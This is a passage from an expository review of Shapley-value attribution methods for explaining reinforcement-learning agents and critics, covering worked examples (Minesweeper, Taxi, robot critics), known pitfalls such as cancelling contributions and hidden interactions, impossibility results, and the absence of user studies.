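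Part of the gain may simply come from correcting for differences in the scale of the inputs. In the standard pendulum task, the speed of rotation ranges from −8 to 8, while the sine and cosine of the angle range from −1 to 1. The largest squared difference is therefore 256 for speed and 4 for each of the others, so with equal weights the similarity of two states depends mostly on speed. Any method that gave speed a lower weight might help, including ordinary rescaling of the inputs. The experiments do not include rescaled inputs or randomly shuffled attributions, which would have separated the effect of scale from any benefit of the Shapley values themselves.

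The researchers also added noise to the observations. On the two-legged walker, SAC's return fell from 314 to 252 at a noise variance of 0.01, while the marginal version's return fell only from 279 to 273. But the version with equal weights lost less than one point, so the attributions were not needed for this robustness. The accompanying theory bounds how much disturbed observations can change the attributions and the return. Stable attributions aren't necessarily accurate, since a method that assigned zero to every feature would be perfectly stable.

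### Minesweeper and Taxi

Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causes or an agent's internal reasoning, and that people naturally read more into them than they contain. Their Minesweeper example shows how to check such an interpretation. The board has 16 squares and two hidden mines. Each square is a feature whose value is either "unopened" or the number of adjacent mines.

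In one position, the visible clues determined where both mines were, yet the two unopened squares that hid them had negative outcome attributions. This means that knowing these squares were unopened lowered the agent's return on average. The researchers hypothesised that this knowledge made the agent more likely to open them. They tested this with the behaviour game and found that every unopened square contributed positively to the probability of opening that same square.

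This supports the hypothesis but doesn't settle it. One move earlier, a mined square also contributed positively to the probability that the agent would open it, but its outcome attribution was not negative. Beechey and colleagues found that knowing this square was unopened raised the probability of the best move far more than the probability of hitting the mine. Explaining an outcome attribution therefore requires knowing how the feature changes the probabilities of all the available moves and what each move is worth, not just the sign of one behaviour attribution.

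A different mistake is to read the value attributions for these positions as advice. Opened squares receive positive shares of the estimate and unopened squares negative ones, because boards with many unopened squares leave more doubt about the mines and tend to have lower returns. A player who tried to change every feature with a negative share would open the mined squares and lose. The same strategy works in the dice game described earlier, where the best policy re-rolls exactly the dice with negative attributions, but a player can't tell the two cases apart from the attributions alone.

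In Taxi, the agent loses 10 points if it tries to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place. The 2023 SVERL paper examined a taxi on its way to a passenger and reported that the taxi's $y$ coordinate contributed more to the return than its $x$ coordinate. According to the paper, an agent given $x$ but not $y$ might mistake its location and attempt a pick-up too early, and learning $y$ prevents this.

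In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues disclosed that the two contributions had been swapped by accident. In the corrected figures, $x$ contributes more than $y$. The original explanation had sounded convincing even though it explained a difference in the wrong direction. They say that their discussion was not entirely incorrect but covered only some of the coalitions. It described what happens when $y$ joins a coalition that already contains $x$. These coalitions carry half of the total weight in the Shapley value of $y$. The discussion left out the other half, and also what $x$ contributes when it joins after $y$.

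### Zeros, signs and shared credit

Nullity guarantees that a feature that never changes a payoff receives a Shapley value of zero. A feature with a value of zero can still change payoffs, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose a robot's critic has two binary features, gear and slope, and all four combinations are equally common.

| | Low gear | High gear |
|---|---|---|
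| Uphill | 5 | 4 |
| Flat | 6 | 9 |

The baseline is 6. For a robot going uphill in low gear, the attributions are

$$\phi_{\text{gear}} = \tfrac12(5.5 - 6) + \tfrac12(5 - 4.5) = 0 \qquad \phi_{\text{slope}} = \tfrac12(4.5 - 6) + \tfrac12(5 - 5.5) = -1$$

The gear receives a Shapley value of zero, although shifting to high gear would lower the estimate from 5 to 4. If the slope is unknown, learning that the robot is in low gear lowers the expected estimate, because low gear is 3 points worse than high gear on flat ground. If the robot is known to be going uphill, learning that it is in low gear raises the expected estimate by the same amount, so the two effects cancel.

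Examples like this are central to a dispute about Shapley explanations in general. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite Marques-Silva and Huang, as well as Kumar and colleagues (2020), for the criticism that Shapley values can assign misleading importance to features. One alternative they describe is the abductive explanation, a set of feature values that guarantees the model's prediction but would no longer do so if any value were removed. In the robot example, neither low gear nor the uphill slope alone guarantees an estimate of 5, so the explanation needs both, and by this standard the gear's score of zero is misleading.

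A defender of Shapley values can answer that an average contribution differs from a guarantee, and that the fault lies in the choice of payoff. If a coalition's payoff is 1 when its features guarantee the estimate and 0 otherwise, the Shapley formula gives gear and slope $1/2$ each. This answer is sound, but it means the usual attributions shouldn't be used to decide which features are irrelevant. Most work on abductive explanations concerns classifiers, which output a category. A critic outputs a continuous number that almost any change to the input will alter slightly, so an analyst who applies abductive explanations to critics must also decide how close to the original estimate is close enough.

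A feature's positive Shapley value doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the estimate. For example, two critics might each have a vehicle's speed as their only feature, with three equally common speeds.

| Speed | First critic | Second critic |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 10 |
| High | 7 | 11 |
| Baseline | 7 | 7 |
| Attribution at medium speed | +3 | +3 |

Going faster lowers the first critic's estimate and raises the second's, but medium speed has an attribution of $+3$ in both. Because there is only one feature, any other method with this baseline and the efficiency property would give the same attribution.

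Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). For sufficiently rich classes of models, which include typical neural networks, any attribution method that satisfies efficiency and linearity can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves when its inputs change. Such methods can still work on some models, such as a critic whose output rises steadily with each feature. The result also doesn't affect the prediction game's use for its own purpose, which is to measure what an observer learns about the estimate from a feature. The paper recommends defining the task first and then querying the model directly. For the vehicle, an engineer can enter a higher speed and read the new estimate, as long as the critic is reliable on the altered state.

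Shapley values also hide interactions by splitting them among the features involved. Suppose a delivery robot may or may not have a parcel and a charged battery, again with all combinations equally common. One critic outputs 10 if the robot has both and 0 otherwise. Another outputs 10 for both, 2.5 for either one alone and −5 for neither. Each critic has a baseline of 2.5, and when the robot has both items, the parcel and the battery each receive $+3.75$ under either critic. Yet losing the parcel would lower the first critic's estimate by 10 and the second's by 7.5.

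The interaction between the two features, which is missing from the attributions, can be calculated from the coalition payoffs as $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$. It is $10 - 5 - 5 + 2.5 = 2.5$ for the first critic and $10 - 6.25 - 6.25 + 2.5 = 0$ for the second. An analyst who already has the payoffs can report the interaction alongside the attributions without computing any more payoffs.

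The choice of critic also limits what can be inferred. Vidal and Ferry stress that many models can perform almost equally well while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Marginal attributions for one trained traffic critic therefore describe only that network, and the ranking of features might differ for a second network with the same accuracy. Before drawing conclusions about traffic itself, an engineer would have to train several critics and see which attributions they share.

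### Evidence from users

Beechey and colleagues call for user studies grounded in real applications, and for tools that help people test the hypotheses that attributions suggest. Their evidence consists of worked examples, and neither of their SVERL papers includes an experiment with users. The RSA2C paper also has no human participants, and evaluates its attributions by how plausible they look in plots and by the agent's return. The closest thing to a benchmark comes from Beechey and Şimşek and from Farhadyar and colleagues, who compare their attributions with exact ones in small games. These tests measure how accurately the attributions are computed, not whether readers understand them.

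Explanations with many features are likely to be hard to understand. Ant's state has 105 features, and few people could make sense of that many separate shares. Beechey and colleagues suggest computing Shapley values for groups of features, such as all the measurements from one leg. However, a group's share is generally not the sum of its members' shares. In the parliamentary vote, parties A and B each have a share of $1/3$, but if they merge, they can pass every motion alone and their joint share is 1.

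A user study of value attributions would need tasks with checkable answers, such as predicting how the critic's estimate will change when one feature changes, or identifying which of several critics is faulty. It would also need a comparison group that can query the critic directly instead of reading attributions, since Bilodeau and colleagues argue that direct queries can work better once the task is clear.
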